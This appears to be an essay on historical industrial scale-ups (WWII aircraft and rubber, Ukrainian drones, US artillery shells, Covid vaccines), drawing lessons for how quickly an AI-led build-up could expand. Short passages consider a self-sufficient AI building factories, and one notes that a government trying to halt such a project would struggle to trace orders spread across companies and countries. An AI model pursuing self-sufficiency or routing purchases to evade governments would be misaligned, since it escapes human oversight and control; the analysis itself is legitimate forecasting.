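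Converting a factory usually meant clearing out the machinery for car parts, keeping any general-purpose tools that suited the new job, and waiting for the rest to arrive. In the spring of 1941, Ford and three other engine makers were behind schedule because they lacked tools. The Martin company's bomber plant in Omaha was supposed to be fully equipped by 1 January 1942 but had only half its machine tools by then. The aircraft industry did not have most of its tools until the end of 1942. Many small firms also preferred to keep supplying the car industry, and became willing subcontractors only after the government restricted civilian production.

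Field estimates that government-owned factories and equipment added about 8% to the private capital of American manufacturers in 1941, 27% in 1942 and 50% in 1944. Between 1940 and 1944, floor space for aircraft production grew perhaps twelvefold and the workforce perhaps sixteenfold. The weight of aircraft produced grew 45-fold, so each worker also produced much more.

### Liberty ships and the learning curve

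Shipyards provided the most famous case of workers getting faster with practice. Yards around the country built the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel, to one design by welding together large prefabricated sections. The first took about eight months from keel laying to delivery, but by 1943 the average was around six weeks. One yard launched a ship in under five days as a publicity exercise. Over the war, the labour needed for each ship fell from more than a million hours to roughly half that.

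Economists describe such falls with a learning curve. If the first ship takes *H* hours, the *N*th takes *H* × *N*^(−*b*), where a larger *b* means faster learning. Each doubling of the total built cuts the hours per ship by the same percentage. If the cut is 20% and the first ship takes a million hours, the second takes 800,000, the fourth 640,000 and the sixty-fourth about 262,000. Hours also fell sharply at aircraft plants, such as Boeing's Seattle factory, which needed 35,400 hours to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later.

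A curve like this can fit the data well even if practice is not the cause. Yards were buying cranes and welding equipment while their workers gained experience, so a curve based on labour hours alone counts the effect of the equipment as learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used National Archives records of the yards' investment and the ships' quality. Adding the investment data changed the estimated rate of learning, and extra capital explained part of the apparent gain. The records also indicated that yards had achieved some of the speed by sacrificing quality. Some of the welded hulls cracked at sea, and a few broke in two.

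Forecasts of robot production based on wartime learning curves should therefore assume that some of the improvement will require spending on new equipment, rather than coming entirely from building more units.

### Synthetic rubber, an industry from almost nothing

In early 1942 Japan seized the plantations of South-East Asia and cut off 97% of America's natural rubber, according to Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*. The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry to replace it. Production of GR-S, the main synthetic, was 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center. Output was 49 times the previous year's in 1943 and 3.7 times in 1944, but only 1.1 times in 1945.

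The work had begun earlier than these figures suggest. German chemists had developed the same rubber, and Standard Oil of New Jersey was planning a programme by November 1940. In February 1941 Jesse Jones, who ran the government's lending agencies, cancelled it. He did not want to spend public money on expensive plants unless there was an extraordinary emergency, and his agency told Standard Oil that the country had enough natural rubber for three years. He soon agreed to four small demonstration plants, but these would only combine the two ingredients of GR-S, styrene and butadiene. Chemical companies already sold styrene. Butadiene had no other commercial use, so hardly anyone had experience of making it, and nobody had started building a butadiene plant by the time of Pearl Harbor.

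Construction was quick once it began. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, nearly 7,000 men at Institute, West Virginia, worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and the first butadiene unit started up in January 1943, after less than ten months of work. The national synthetic rubber programme eventually had 51 plants that cost about $700 million to build and $2 million a day to run.

Standard Oil had designed the programme around butadiene from petroleum, which was expected to be cheaper in the long run and would give oil companies a market for their by-products. The process was complicated and untested, and the three largest petroleum plants did not start production until 1944. Plants that used alcohol, which could come from surplus crops, were simpler to build, and by the end of June 1944 they had produced about three quarters of the butadiene. Field doubts that the Allies could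 have invaded France that month without their output.

In the meantime the country had to use less rubber. In 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee recommended nationwide petrol rationing, a speed limit of 35 miles per hour and an average of no more than 5,000 miles a year per car. The petrol rationing was mainly to save tyres. Rubber consumption fell by half between 1941 and 1942. *The Die Is Cast*, a Time article from the period, called the delay in starting the programme "the worst scandal of the U.S. war effort".

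Field calculates that the government could have bought and stored the same quantity of natural rubber before the war for about $780 million, around a third of what the synthetic programme cost. Manufacturers also still had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost every product. At the end of 1944 the country had 93,650 long tons of natural rubber left, less than a sixth of its peak stock.

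### How the government secured cooperation

The main inducement for companies was money without much risk. Under most aircraft contracts, which were "cost plus fixed fee", the government repaid a firm's audited costs and added an agreed sum for each plane. A firm would not lose money if the plane was harder to build than expected, and it could not increase its fee by running up costs. The law capped the markup, at 4% by the end of the war, and Ilzetzki notes that most aircraft makers had lower profit margins during the war than before or after. The government also paid for the plants that companies feared would stand empty in peacetime. The Defense Plant Corporation, another of Jones's agencies, owned many of them and leased them to the firms that ran them.

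The United States struggled to allocate aluminium during the war. Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to direct industry, and at first it relied on priority ratings that told suppliers which orders to fill first. The armed services gave top ratings to more orders than suppliers had metal for, so a top rating did not guarantee delivery, and companies hoarded what they could get. The aircraft programme needed more than 80% of the country's aluminium, yet in January 1942 the Navy was still using the metal for soda fountains and lockers. In March 1943 the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, Charles E. Wilson, told Roosevelt that poor management had caused late deliveries, but the Army Air Forces insisted that the cause was a shortage of materials.

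The Controlled Materials Plan replaced priority ratings with allotted quantities of materials. It came into use in the second quarter of 1943, about eighteen months after the United States entered the war. The War Production Board divided the available steel, copper and aluminium among the services and other agencies, and each agency could approve only as much production as its share covered. After that summer, aluminium rarely held up aircraft production, partly because factories had also become better at shaping it.

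The aircraft industry and its suppliers grew from perhaps 100,000 workers in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. Assembly lines made this possible by dividing a skilled mechanic's job into simple tasks that a newcomer could learn quickly. Women made up about 5% of the workforce in airframe plants in January 1942 and 40% in August 1944, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944). Employers also hired many Black workers whom they had previously turned away. New plants in the interior drew workers from places where fewer employers were competing for labour.

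Recruiting workers was easier than keeping them. In 1942 aircraft manufacturers had to hire 2,100 workers to increase employment by 1,000. The government had frozen wages at their March 1942 levels and had to approve any increase, so firms could not freely outbid each other for workers. Absence rates in 1943 and 1944 were 6–8%, high enough that the Army Air Forces (AAF) ran surveys to find out why. The AAF also got draft deferments for skilled technicians and supervisors, whom the factories especially needed to oversee so many beginners.

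Union leaders promised after Pearl Harbor not to strike for the rest of the war, and in return a government board settled disputes. But coal miners struck repeatedly in 1943, and workers held nearly 5,000 strikes in 1944, more than in any earlier year, though most were short. The government sometimes took over important plants that strikes had stopped or threatened, and the Army Air Forces reluctantly became responsible for running any aircraft plants taken over. The strikes slowed some plants but took up only a tiny fraction of total working time.

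### Force and the Soviet evacuation

The Soviet Union relied much more on force. After Germany invaded in June 1941, the authorities moved more than 1,500 factories east by train, to the Volga, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. Many workers travelled with the machines and restarted them in unfinished buildings. An unhappy riveter at Willow Run could take a job in Detroit, but from December 1941 anyone who left a job in the Soviet war industries without permission could go to prison as a deserter.

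Arms production fell steeply during the move, then recovered in 1942 to well above its earlier level. Coercion does not explain all of the recovery, since many people had their own reasons to want Germany defeated. The factories also moved existing equipment and some of the people who knew how to use it, which was probably quicker than designing a plant like Willow Run and training a new workforce.

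### Whether mobilisation raised productivity

Economists still disagree about whether the war made American industry more efficient. Ilzetzki finds that it made aircraft plants more efficient, and gives evidence that demand was part of the cause.

Earlier studies of learning had trouble separating cause from effect. A plant that had built many aircraft was usually efficient, but the government may have sent it more orders because it was already efficient. In Ilzetzki's data on 61 plants, those that went on to build the most were more efficient to begin with. Ilzetzki therefore predicts demand at each plant from how many aircraft of the same broad type all the other plants were making. If generals suddenly wanted more bombers, every bomber plant got more work, whether or not it was efficient.

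Ilzetzki finds that 1% more demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were larger at plants that already had little spare capacity. Those plants sent more work to subcontractors and kept absenteeism down, and there is some evidence that they were quicker to adopt assembly-line methods. Longer hours do not explain the improvement, because the working week shortened after 1942 while productivity kept rising.

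*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds the opposite for manufacturing as a whole. It estimates that total factor productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, which would make factories about a tenth less productive in 1944 than in 1941. Between 1941 and 1948, the estimated fall is 1.4% a year. Manufacturers had switched from goods they knew well to unfamiliar ones, and shortages kept interrupting their work. After the war they stopped making most of the weapons, so much of what they had learned was no longer useful.

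Field explains how productivity could fall even while every factory was improving. Suppose a country makes only heavy bombers. Each B-24 gets cheaper to build as workers gain experience, and then the factory switches to the B-29, which starts out far more expensive and also gets cheaper over time. Costs fall in almost every month, but whether the country has become better at making bombers depends on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much, but it flew further, carried more and had a pressurised cabin. Nobody sold one on an open market, so there is no good way to determine its value. Wartime government statisticians assumed that munitions prices had stayed flat.

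The same difficulty affects Field's own estimates for the war years, which use consumer prices to value weapons, although consumers didn't buy them. Field accepts that these estimates are less certain than the comparison of 1941 with 1948, two years when factories mostly made civilian goods. Robert Gordon, another economist, is still not convinced by the argument as a whole.

Ilzetzki and Field could both be right, because a factory might lose a year of efficiency by changing products and then improve every month afterwards. Ilzetzki's method compares plants with one another in the same month, so it can't detect a loss that affected all of them at once. Field's evidence is stronger on the efficiency lost by changing products, while Ilzetzki's is stronger on what happens in a plant once it has settled into making one product.

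### What carries over to an AI-led build-up

The aircraft companies were badly short of managers and engineers. The five leading airframe firms had an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. According to a study quoted in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on how fast they could expand. An AI-led build-up could do much better, because a company could put copies of a capable AI engineer in every plant at once. The copies could redraw parts overnight after a design change, though somebody would still have to cut the new dies. They could also find spare capacity among thousands of subcontractors and work out how much aluminium each factory needed. This might have cut many months from the year and a half or more that Ford took to get from its first bomber to producing one an hour.

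A shortage of machine tools would be harder for AI to overcome. The wartime shortage lasted from 1940 to 1942, although the government was willing to pay almost anything, because the small, specialised industry that made the tools could not grow quickly. Chip plants depend even more heavily on a few suppliers, such as ASML. An AI might design tools that are better or easier to make, but the early factories would have to use what existing suppliers could deliver.

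The government could halt car production, freeze wages and limit how far people drove, and most people put up with this because the country was at war. It would not automatically have these powers in peacetime. A company that wanted to build robots in car plants would then have to outbid car buyers or persuade a government to treat the project as an emergency. Jones's decision on rubber shows the risk of relying on a government to do that. Officials had known about the danger for years, but one well-placed official, Jones, doubted that it was urgent and delayed the response by about a year.

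Production targets can also distort what factories make. The White House wanted as many complete planes as possible, so the AAF and the manufacturers neglected spare parts. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for spare parts. AI systems trying to become self-sufficient in Cotra's sense would have to avoid this mistake, since they would need to keep old machines running as well as build new ones.

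The wartime figures may understate how fast an AI-led build-up could grow, for two reasons. First, aircraft production levelled off in 1944 mainly because the military reduced its requirements, so the low multiplier for that year is not evidence of a physical limit. Second, bombers could not help build more bombers, whereas robots could go straight from one factory to building the next if they could do the work of builders and toolmakers.

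## Drones and artillery shells for Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused a sudden, very large rise in demand for two very different weapons. Ukraine's army needed 155 mm artillery shells, the size NATO armies use, and small drones, partly to make up for the shortage of shells. By 2024 Ukraine was making millions of drones a year. American shell output had not tripled by March 2026, although the US Army had planned to increase it sevenfold.

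### Output, targets and missed dates

The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that usually has four propellers. The pilot wears goggles that show its camera view. Typically, the drone carries an explosive charge and the pilot flies it into the target.

| Year | Ukrainian drones | US 155 mm shells a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A few thousand (FPV only) | 14,000 (early in the year) |
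| 2023 | 600,000 to 800,000 | Over 28,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 40,000 (late in the year) |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | 40,000 (July) |
| 2026 | 7 million planned in January; 10 million a year by July | 36,000 (March) |

The 2022 drone figure and the lower one for 2023 come from the Georgetown Security Studies Review. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives the higher 2023 figure, the totals for the next two years and the January plan. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in July President Volodymyr Zelensky put production at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million with foreign support. Based on the higher 2023 figure, drone output grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year up to 2025, doubling roughly every ten months. American aircraft output grew somewhat faster at the start of the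 1940s. At its growth rate between early 2022 and March 2026, American shell output would take about three years to double.

Most of the drone figures come from a government at war, and officials do not always distinguish factories' capacity from their actual output. In January 2026 the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) put the capacity of more than 160 FPV drone makers at over 8 million a year. The armed forces had received about 3 million FPVs in 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). But by early October 2026 the defence ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

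The US Army kept postponing its shell target. In February 2024 it planned to make 75,000 shells a month by April 2025 and 100,000 by October, according to UNITED24 Media, but it missed both dates. In June 2025 the Army's armaments chief still expected to be only a few months late (Defense One, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, 2025). *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) found that output had not risen for nearly a year. The Pentagon's inspector general put output at 36,000 a month in March 2026, below the Army's earlier figure of 40,000, so either production fell or the two offices were counting differently.

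The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells in the year to March 2024. It delivered about half by the deadline and reached the million around the end of 2024. In January 2024 the European Commission said the EU had the capacity to make a million shells a year and aimed for two million by the end of 2025, but actual output was probably lower. In November 2026 the German arms maker Rheinmetall cut its target from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026).

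### Existing parts and new forges

An FPV drone needs a frame, motors, propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small circuit board to keep it stable. Factories were already making all of these parts for racing drones and aerial photography. A person with a soldering iron and some practice can assemble a drone at home. *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish research centre OSW, describes a surge in Ukrainians doing so in makeshift workshops. The number of new companies registering in Ukraine's aircraft industry, mostly to make drones, rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024.

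Artillery shells have no civilian version. Workers at a metal parts plant heat a steel block, press it into a hollow body and machine it to a precise shape. A second plant fills the body with explosive. Army Times (2026) reports that the inspector general found a shortage of metal bodies is keeping the Army from reaching 100,000 shells a month. Four plants were supposed to supply the bodies, and Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives their monthly figures.

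| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Made in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |

The plants were making about 46,000 shell bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells, so the metal parts may not have been the only constraint that spring. The Army had also missed its goal for filling and packing shells, a stage that is cheaper to expand than body production. A new filling plant in Kansas cost the Army $36 million for 12,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*, while the Mesquite plant cost $469 million for a planned 30,000 bodies. The Army expects to have the capacity to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it may not have enough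 bodies to use that capacity.

The Mesquite plant failed partly because the Army and its contractor, General Dynamics, tried to save time by adapting available machinery instead of ordering new equipment. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, recounts that they bought machinery designed for an older shell, the M107, to make the M795, which is longer and heavier. The contractor started work in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made one shell body that met the specifications. General Dynamics is now replacing the equipment.

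Drone makers also started from what was available, but they could change the drone to fit the parts. If one motor was out of stock, a workshop could fit another and adjust the frame. At Mesquite the shell's design was fixed, so the engineers had to adapt the machines to it. Ford had a similar problem at Willow Run, where its dies suited only one version of a bomber.

Having many makers also limits the damage when one fails. Ukraine could lose several of its 160 FPV companies without much effect on total output, whereas Mesquite alone accounted for 30% of the planned American supply of shells.

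### Testing and approval

A shell has to survive the shock of firing, and one that bursts in the barrel can kill the gun crew. Armies therefore test new production lines at length and then check each batch. Rheinmetall cut its 2026 sales forecast partly because of likely delays in accepting batches of artillery ammunition, according to its notice to investors, *Anpassung der Gesamtjahreserwartung aufgrund wahrscheinlicher Verzögerungen bei der Beauftragung für das Boxer-Projekt* (2026).

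Armies can tolerate far more failures from drones. OSW estimates that 60–80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, and that jamming stopped up to three quarters of both sides' drones in 2024. When an attack fails, the army usually loses a cheap drone and the pilot is unharmed, so a maker can send a new model to the front and let soldiers find its faults.

This left Ukraine's drone forces with more than 250 models, built to varying standards, and units had to learn different operating procedures. In December 2024 the government began requiring suppliers to certify that their drones met technical standards. OSW reports that the rules slowed purchases and created new opportunities for corruption. In June 2025 the defence ministry introduced DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where brigades order drones from approved makers. Drones in stock now reach units in nine days on average,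 according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026).

### Why shell makers want long contracts

A workshop that assembles drones loses little if orders stop and it has to close, but a forge is a much larger financial risk. The Mesquite plant was supposed to make 360,000 shell bodies a year. At full output, its $469 million cost would come to about $130 a body over ten years, or about $650 if orders ended after two. Before the invasion, American plants made only about as many shells as the Army and Marine Corps fired in training, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A company could reasonably fear that demand would fall back to that level after the war.

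Governments can take on this risk by paying for the plant or by promising to buy its output for years. Germany gave Rheinmetall a framework contract worth up to €8.5 billion in June 2024, and the company opened a large new ammunition plant at Unterlüß in August 2025, about eighteen months after breaking ground. France did something similar on a smaller scale in November 2026, ordering the company KNDS to raise one plant's capacity from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 by 2029 and buying 50,000 shells (Großwald, *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year*, 2026). Even with that order, the plant's capacity would grow by only about a third a year.

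US government auditors found in November 2026 that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to its needs, according to *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026). That makes it hard for a manufacturer to judge how many shells the government will want in five years. General Dynamics is nevertheless spending its own money, reportedly $200 million, to finish the Mesquite plant. The Army has declined to invest more in the plant, but foreign governments want to keep buying shells.

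Money and urgency explain some of the difference between drones and shells. Ukraine signed about $8 billion of drone contracts in the first half of 2026. The US Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). Ukraine was fighting for its survival, while the United States was mostly replacing stocks after giving away more than three million shells. But urgency did not make shell plants easy to build in Ukraine. Rheinmetall's planned factory there faces closure after more than two and a half years without making a shell, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026). A large forge within range of Russian missiles is also a much easier target than hundreds of scattered workshops.

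### Volunteers, soldiers and officials

Early in the war, the Ukrainian state bought too few drones for its front-line units. Volunteers made up much of the shortfall with money raised from the public, so the first small manufacturers had customers before the state was ready to buy from them. The industry lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022 and made a profit of over 4.6 billion in 2023.

Soldiers influence what the factories make. Brigades choose their own drone models on DOT-Chain, so a maker whose drones keep failing can lose its customers. Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes* that units also earn "e-points" for successful strikes and spend them on equipment. These choices give designers information they could not get from a laboratory, but the system depends on soldiers reporting honestly and officials letting them choose.

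Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable show that the industry can respond quickly but can also misjudge what to build. The cable carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming has no effect. According to OSW, Ukraine had early models in 2023 but dropped them for drones with AI guidance, which were not yet reliable enough for wide use. Russia first used cable drones in the summer of 2024 and gained a serious advantage with them. Ukraine tested its own in March 2025 and delivered the first in April. By the end of the year the army had received 374,000 through the procurement agency, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

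The shortage of people was mainly in the army, and it made drones more attractive. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones could hold several kilometres of front that had previously needed dozens of soldiers in trenches. Those operators still need workers to assemble replacements for the drones they lose. Ukraine therefore exempts many defence workers from conscription, as the United States did in the 1940s.

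### Chinese parts

Ukraine can assemble drones quickly because China already makes the parts. Chinese factories supply motors, batteries, carbon fibre, cameras and electronics, as well as about 90% of the fibre-optic cable on the market. They also made 98% of the lightest complete drones that Ukraine imported in 2024, nearly 600,000 of them.

China has required export licences for some drones and components since September 2023 and could tighten the rules at any time. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling drones to Ukraine and the EU, but OSW found no sign of this in customs data. Most Chinese drones and parts reach Ukraine through other countries, and Poland's drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. OSW therefore thinks that a ban aimed only at Ukraine would have little effect, and that a ban on exports to everyone is unlikely.

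Dependence on suppliers can cause problems even if none of them refuses to sell. Sharp rises in component prices put contracts for fibre-optic drones at risk, and the defence ministry had to let contract prices adjust so that makers could keep delivering.

### What an AI could build quickly

To get machines built soon, an AI could copy the drone makers and design them around motors, batteries and sensors that factories already produce in large numbers. People could then begin assembly without waiting for a new factory. If a part ran short, the AI could redesign the machine around a substitute within hours and send new instructions to every workshop. But the available parts would limit what the machine could do. FPV drones carry small charges over short distances, and OSW does not expect drones ever to replace conventional weapons completely.

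Much of what a self-sufficient AI would need is more like an artillery shell than a drone. A chip plant can't substitute hobby components for ASML's machines, and its engineers need months of testing before the chips are good enough to sell. An AI could avoid some mistakes, perhaps including the one at Mesquite, but the owners would still want to know who would pay for the plant.

Building from existing parts also leaves the AI dependent on whoever makes them. A government that wanted to stop an AI-led project could try to cut off its supply of motors or batteries. But it would have trouble telling the project's orders from a toy maker's, especially if the project bought through several companies in different countries. Stopping all exports would be more effective, but the exporting country's factories would lose their foreign customers.

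## Covid vaccines: fast production and uneven acceptance

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of a new coronavirus in January 2020. By the end of 2021, the makers of just four vaccines had produced enough doses for roughly 3 billion people, according to *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022). But in Bulgaria, which could buy doses through the European Union as its richer neighbours did, fewer than three people in ten had completed the initial course by then. While biology and a shortage of factories had slowed production, the main obstacle in Bulgaria was that people didn't want the vaccine.

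### From sequence to authorisation in eleven months

Developing a new vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer, according to *Vaccine Development*, an explainer from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Moderna, a biotech company that had never brought a product to market, developed its Covid vaccine in eleven months.

| Date | Moderna's vaccine | Days since the sequence |
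|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese authorities share the sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Researchers settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for trials | 27 |
| 16 March | Phase 1 trial starts | 65 |
| 29 May | Phase 2 trial starts | 139 |
| Late July | Phase 3 trial starts | About 200 |
| 18 December | The US regulator authorises emergency use | 342 |

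The dates up to February come from a Moderna announcement that Pharma's Almanac (2020) reposted, and the authorisation date comes from *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021). Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were slightly faster, and Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December.

Design took two of the 342 days because researchers had already done the hard part. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. A vaccinated person's cells use it to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. The natural spike changes shape when it fuses with a cell, so designers altered two of its building blocks to hold it in its earlier shape. This fix came from research on MERS, a related coronavirus, according to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*. An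 AI that designed the vaccine in two seconds would have saved two days, though it might have saved years if nobody had studied MERS.

### What the trials could skip

In May 2020 the US health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme to accelerate vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that the six companies in the programme saved time mainly by overlapping steps that usually follow one another. Those that had reached phase 3, the large final trial, had started it before finishing phase 1, the first small safety trial. Some ran animal studies alongside human trials or relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type. One company said it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time spent three weeks. Another shortcut was to pick a dose that seemed likely to work without first finding the lowest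 effective one.

All six companies still tested their vaccines on small groups before large ones. Moderna (2020) told US government advisers that before it could start phase 3, it needed safety and immune results from people after their second dose, and evidence that the vaccine protected animals.

Phase 3 then had to go at the speed of the human body. Moderna gave 30,420 volunteers two injections of either vaccine or placebo, 28 days apart. The main result counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second injection, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*, so nothing that happened to a volunteer in the first six weeks contributed to it. After that, the researchers had to wait for enough people to fall ill. Because the two groups were about the same size, a vaccine's efficacy was roughly

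1 − (cases among the vaccinated ÷ cases on placebo).

*nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports 94% efficacy for Moderna's vaccine, based on 11 Covid cases among vaccinated participants and 185 among those given a placebo. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* reports 95% efficacy for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in a trial of about 44,000 people, with 8 cases in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group.

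The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also wanted to watch for side effects. It typically expects at least six months of data after the last dose for a full licence, but it accepted a median of two months for emergency use. Most side effects appear within six weeks. Part of the usual wait therefore came from how much evidence the FDA chose to require.

Moderna's vaccine was authorised nearly five months after its phase 3 trial began. Even with a perfect design and every volunteer injected on the first day, it would have taken about three months, because the doses were 28 days apart and were followed by two months of follow-up. A more intelligent designer could not have made the volunteers' immune systems respond faster. A larger trial would have collected cases sooner, as would deliberately infecting volunteers, at some risk to them. An AI might one day predict a vaccine's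 effects well enough to make much of the trial unnecessary, but regulators would first have to trust its predictions, which they would usually check with a trial.

### Factories built before the results

Companies normally wait for the phase 3 results before building production lines, because most vaccines fail. The US government paid them to start early. In August 2020, four months before authorisation, it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Moderna at $12.25 each, plus $3 a dose if the vaccine won emergency authorisation by the end of January 2021. By the autumn it had signed large contracts for six vaccines, only three of which the FDA had authorised by the end of 2021. Bown cites a model by other economists that suggests the government should have spent more than three times as much and backed 27 candidates, since a delay would cost far more than some wasted factories.

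Bown and Bollyky traced the production of six vaccines through dozens of companies and nearly 100 sites. Pfizer mostly used its own plants in the United States. One in Missouri made DNA, another in Massachusetts used it to make mRNA, and a third in Michigan combined the mRNA with tiny fatty particles and filled the vials. Moderna had only a small plant for trial batches, so it hired contractors. Lonza made its mRNA in New Hampshire, CordenPharma supplied the fatty particles and Catalent filled the vials. An AI that needed to produce something quickly could also hire contractors, if they had spare capacity.

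Most vaccine companies had little spare manufacturing capacity. Pfizer made room in its own plants by moving some of its other medicines to outside manufacturers. BioNTech's chief executive, Uğur Şahin, said in January 2021 that no suitable specialised factories were standing unused. Specialised supplies also ran short. Some vaccines are grown in tanks lined with disposable bags, and in May 2021 the vice president of ABEC, which makes the bags, said many customers were waiting 10 to 12 months for them. Skilled workers were scarce too. The US Government Accountability Office reports that officials sped up visas for technicians to install foreign equipment and asked for 16 defence staff to do quality control at two plants.

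Poor workmanship caused even longer delays. In March 2021 a plant run by Emergent BioSolutions, which was making the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, had to close for four months. About 300 million doses went to waste because they were contaminated or had expired.

Operation Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month. In February, the United States became the first economy outside China to make 100 million doses available, but others soon overtook it. By the end of the year, European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion and American plants 1 billion. Pfizer and Moderna expanded mainly in Europe, partly because the US government owned the first doses made in the United States and the companies did not know when they could export. Like makers of artillery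 shells, they also had little reason to build plants that would stand idle once the emergency ended.

### Priority orders and the medicines they displaced

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the US government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. A company with a "priority-rated" contract must pass the rating on to its suppliers, who have to fill that company's orders first and may not charge more for doing so. Customers whose orders are delayed as a result can't sue the supplier.

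One of them was Horizon Therapeutics, which sold Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease. Catalent had agreed to fill the vials, but a rated vaccine order forced it to break the contract, which disrupted supplies of the drug. Nobody knows how many other contracts were broken for the same reason.

Pfizer refused a rated contract in July 2020 and agreed to take payment only for authorised doses it delivered. By December it was running short of components, perhaps because rival vaccine makers had first claim on them, so it asked for a rating, which it received on 22 December.

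As with aluminium in 1942, priority ratings did not increase the amount of scarce supplies. Bown suggests the price rule may even have prolonged the shortages, because suppliers who could not charge more had less reason to expand. The government paid one major supplier, Cytiva, $32 million to add capacity, but that was probably too little.

The ratings also caused trouble abroad. The head of the Serum Institute of India, which was making the AstraZeneca vaccine, accused the United States of imposing an export embargo on supplies. The United States had not imposed an embargo, but the ratings gave American vaccine makers priority for many of the same materials. In June 2021 the government removed the ratings of three vaccines that the FDA had not authorised.

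### Who accepted the vaccine

In 2021, supply still limited vaccination in much of the world. Richer countries soon had enough doses, but the share of people who took them varied widely. EU members bought vaccines jointly, yet by the end of the year nearly nine in ten people in Portugal had completed the initial course, about three times the share in Bulgaria.

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues studied why 177 countries fared so differently up to the end of September 2021. They first adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions that governments can't easily change, including the seasons, altitude, income and population density. They then tested 28 other factors, one at a time. Official scores of pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infections. Countries where people trusted the government or one another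 had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. Neither kind of trust was associated with the share of infected people who died.

For vaccination, they examined only upper-middle-income and high-income countries, because many poorer ones could not get enough doses. In those countries, higher trust in government and higher trust between people each went with a larger share of people who had received at least one dose. They also estimated that global infections would have been about 13% lower if every country had at least matched Denmark's trust in government, and 40% lower if every country had at least matched its trust between people. Both estimates assume that trust itself reduces infections.

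The study can't show that trust was the cause. Trust between people was lowest where inequality and corruption were high, and testing factors one at a time can't separate their effects. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because some of the trust surveys were done during the pandemic, when a government may have earned trust by handling it well. National averages don't show whether the people who trusted the government were the ones who got vaccinated. The link between vaccination and trust in government was statistically weaker than the others and would have missed the strict threshold that Bollyky and colleagues set for their 28 factors. The study is reasonable evidence that trust helped, but the 40% figure is much less reliable.

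### Persuasion, payment and compulsion

Vaccine refusal can last for any length of time. Someone who has turned down a vaccine for months can change their mind and get the injection that afternoon, or they may never accept it. The organisers of a clinical trial, by contrast, can estimate when the trial will end.

In a Swedish experiment reported in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021), Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered people a small payment, about $24, to get vaccinated within 30 days. This raised uptake by about four percentage points, from roughly 72%.

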